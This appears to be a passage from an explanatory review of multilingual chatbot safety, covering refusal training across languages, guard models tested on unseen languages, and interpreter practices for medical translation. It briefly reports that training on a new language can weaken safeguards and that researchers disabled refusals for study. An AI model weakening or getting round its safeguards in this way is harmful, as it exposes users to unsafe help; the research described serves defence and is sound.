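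According to *How I Aligned Your Model*, *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested 12 European languages and found that English-only refusal training transferred unevenly to other languages. The researchers first disabled the models' existing refusals so that they could see what each kind of training taught.

Lemofouet and colleagues also describe methods that don't require retraining. One copies selected layers from a safer model into a model specialised in a low-resource language. Another edits a small subset of the model's weights. It made attacks in eight languages less successful, with little effect on reasoning. The review cites evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its safeguards, even if all the new text is harmless. A developer who adds Twi to a chatbot should therefore test its refusals again, including those in English.

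### Can this work for thousands of languages?

There are more than 7,000 languages, too many for each to get its own guard like LionGuard, but a guard can work in languages missing from its safety training. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of their guard on two to 12 languages and tested each version on 17. The average score on their own test prompts was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with 12, so most of the benefit came from the first few languages.

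Their nine-language version averaged 84.95 across the 17 languages. If this is the same model that scored 85.15 on its nine training languages, the average for the other eight is:

(17 × 84.95 − 9 × 85.15) / 8 ≈ 84.7

The guard did almost as well in the new languages as in the ones it had trained on. However, the new ones were Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, all of which have far more digital text than Lao or Twi.

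Transfer between languages is less reliable in other cases. LionGuard 2 correctly judged 85.5% of native speakers' test cases in Chinese and 79.5% in Malay, although its training data contained almost no text written entirely in either language. The same approach failed in Tamil. The training data in the o1-mini experiment included neither Swahili nor Javanese, and Llama became slightly safer in both languages while Qwen became less safe. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly helps in languages that were already well represented in pretraining.

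Finding speakers to write and check safety examples would be a much bigger obstacle than the number of examples needed. If 64 per language were enough, as in the repair by Aziz and colleagues, 7,000 languages would need 448,000 examples, and CultureGuard's dataset already has 386,661 for nine languages. For many languages, though, the underlying model would still handle the language too poorly for 64 examples to help, and would first need training on more ordinary text.

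### What interpreters can teach developers

Professional interpreters did better than relatives partly because they relayed what people said instead of answering for them. A chatbot could similarly restate a message in plain words before responding. Rewriting patients' accounts this way improved models' diagnoses but also introduced invented details, so the chatbot should show the user its restatement and let them correct it.

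An interpreter who isn't sure what a family means by *intoxicado* can ask. A chatbot could do the same, which might reduce both misunderstandings and needless refusals. Asking would do less to stop people who want harmful help, since they can lie about their purpose. It can also be dangerous in an emergency. If a baby has stopped breathing, the chatbot needs to tell the parent to call an ambulance, whatever else is unclear.

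To test this in Hausa, researchers could have native speakers write a clear and an ambiguous version of each message. A good model would answer the clear messages and ask for clarification only on the ambiguous ones, since needless questions would annoy users. The test should also score the final answer, because a model that misread the original message may also misread the user's clarification.

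The same difficulty makes it less useful to have patients repeat their instructions. A pharmacist who watches parents measure a dose can see whether the syringe holds 1.2 ml or 12 ml. A chatbot would have to judge the parents' reply with the same poor grasp of their language that may have garbled the instructions. If the chatbot wrote the dose in digits as well as words, the parents could at least compare it with the label.

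According to Martos and colleagues in September 2025, Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act requires human review of automated translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential, when the text contains "complex, nonliteral or technical language", or when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions, and "nonliteral" language includes idioms.

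Review takes time that families may not have. A hospital can sometimes get a professional translation within 90 to 120 minutes, but it usually takes days. Correcting a machine's draft can be much faster, as Brewster and colleagues found for Somali, but the hospital still needs an available Somali translator.

The rule, as Martos and colleagues describe it, also concerns translated documents. If a parent at home asks a chatbot in Somali about a dose and it answers in Somali, there is no translated document for anyone to review.
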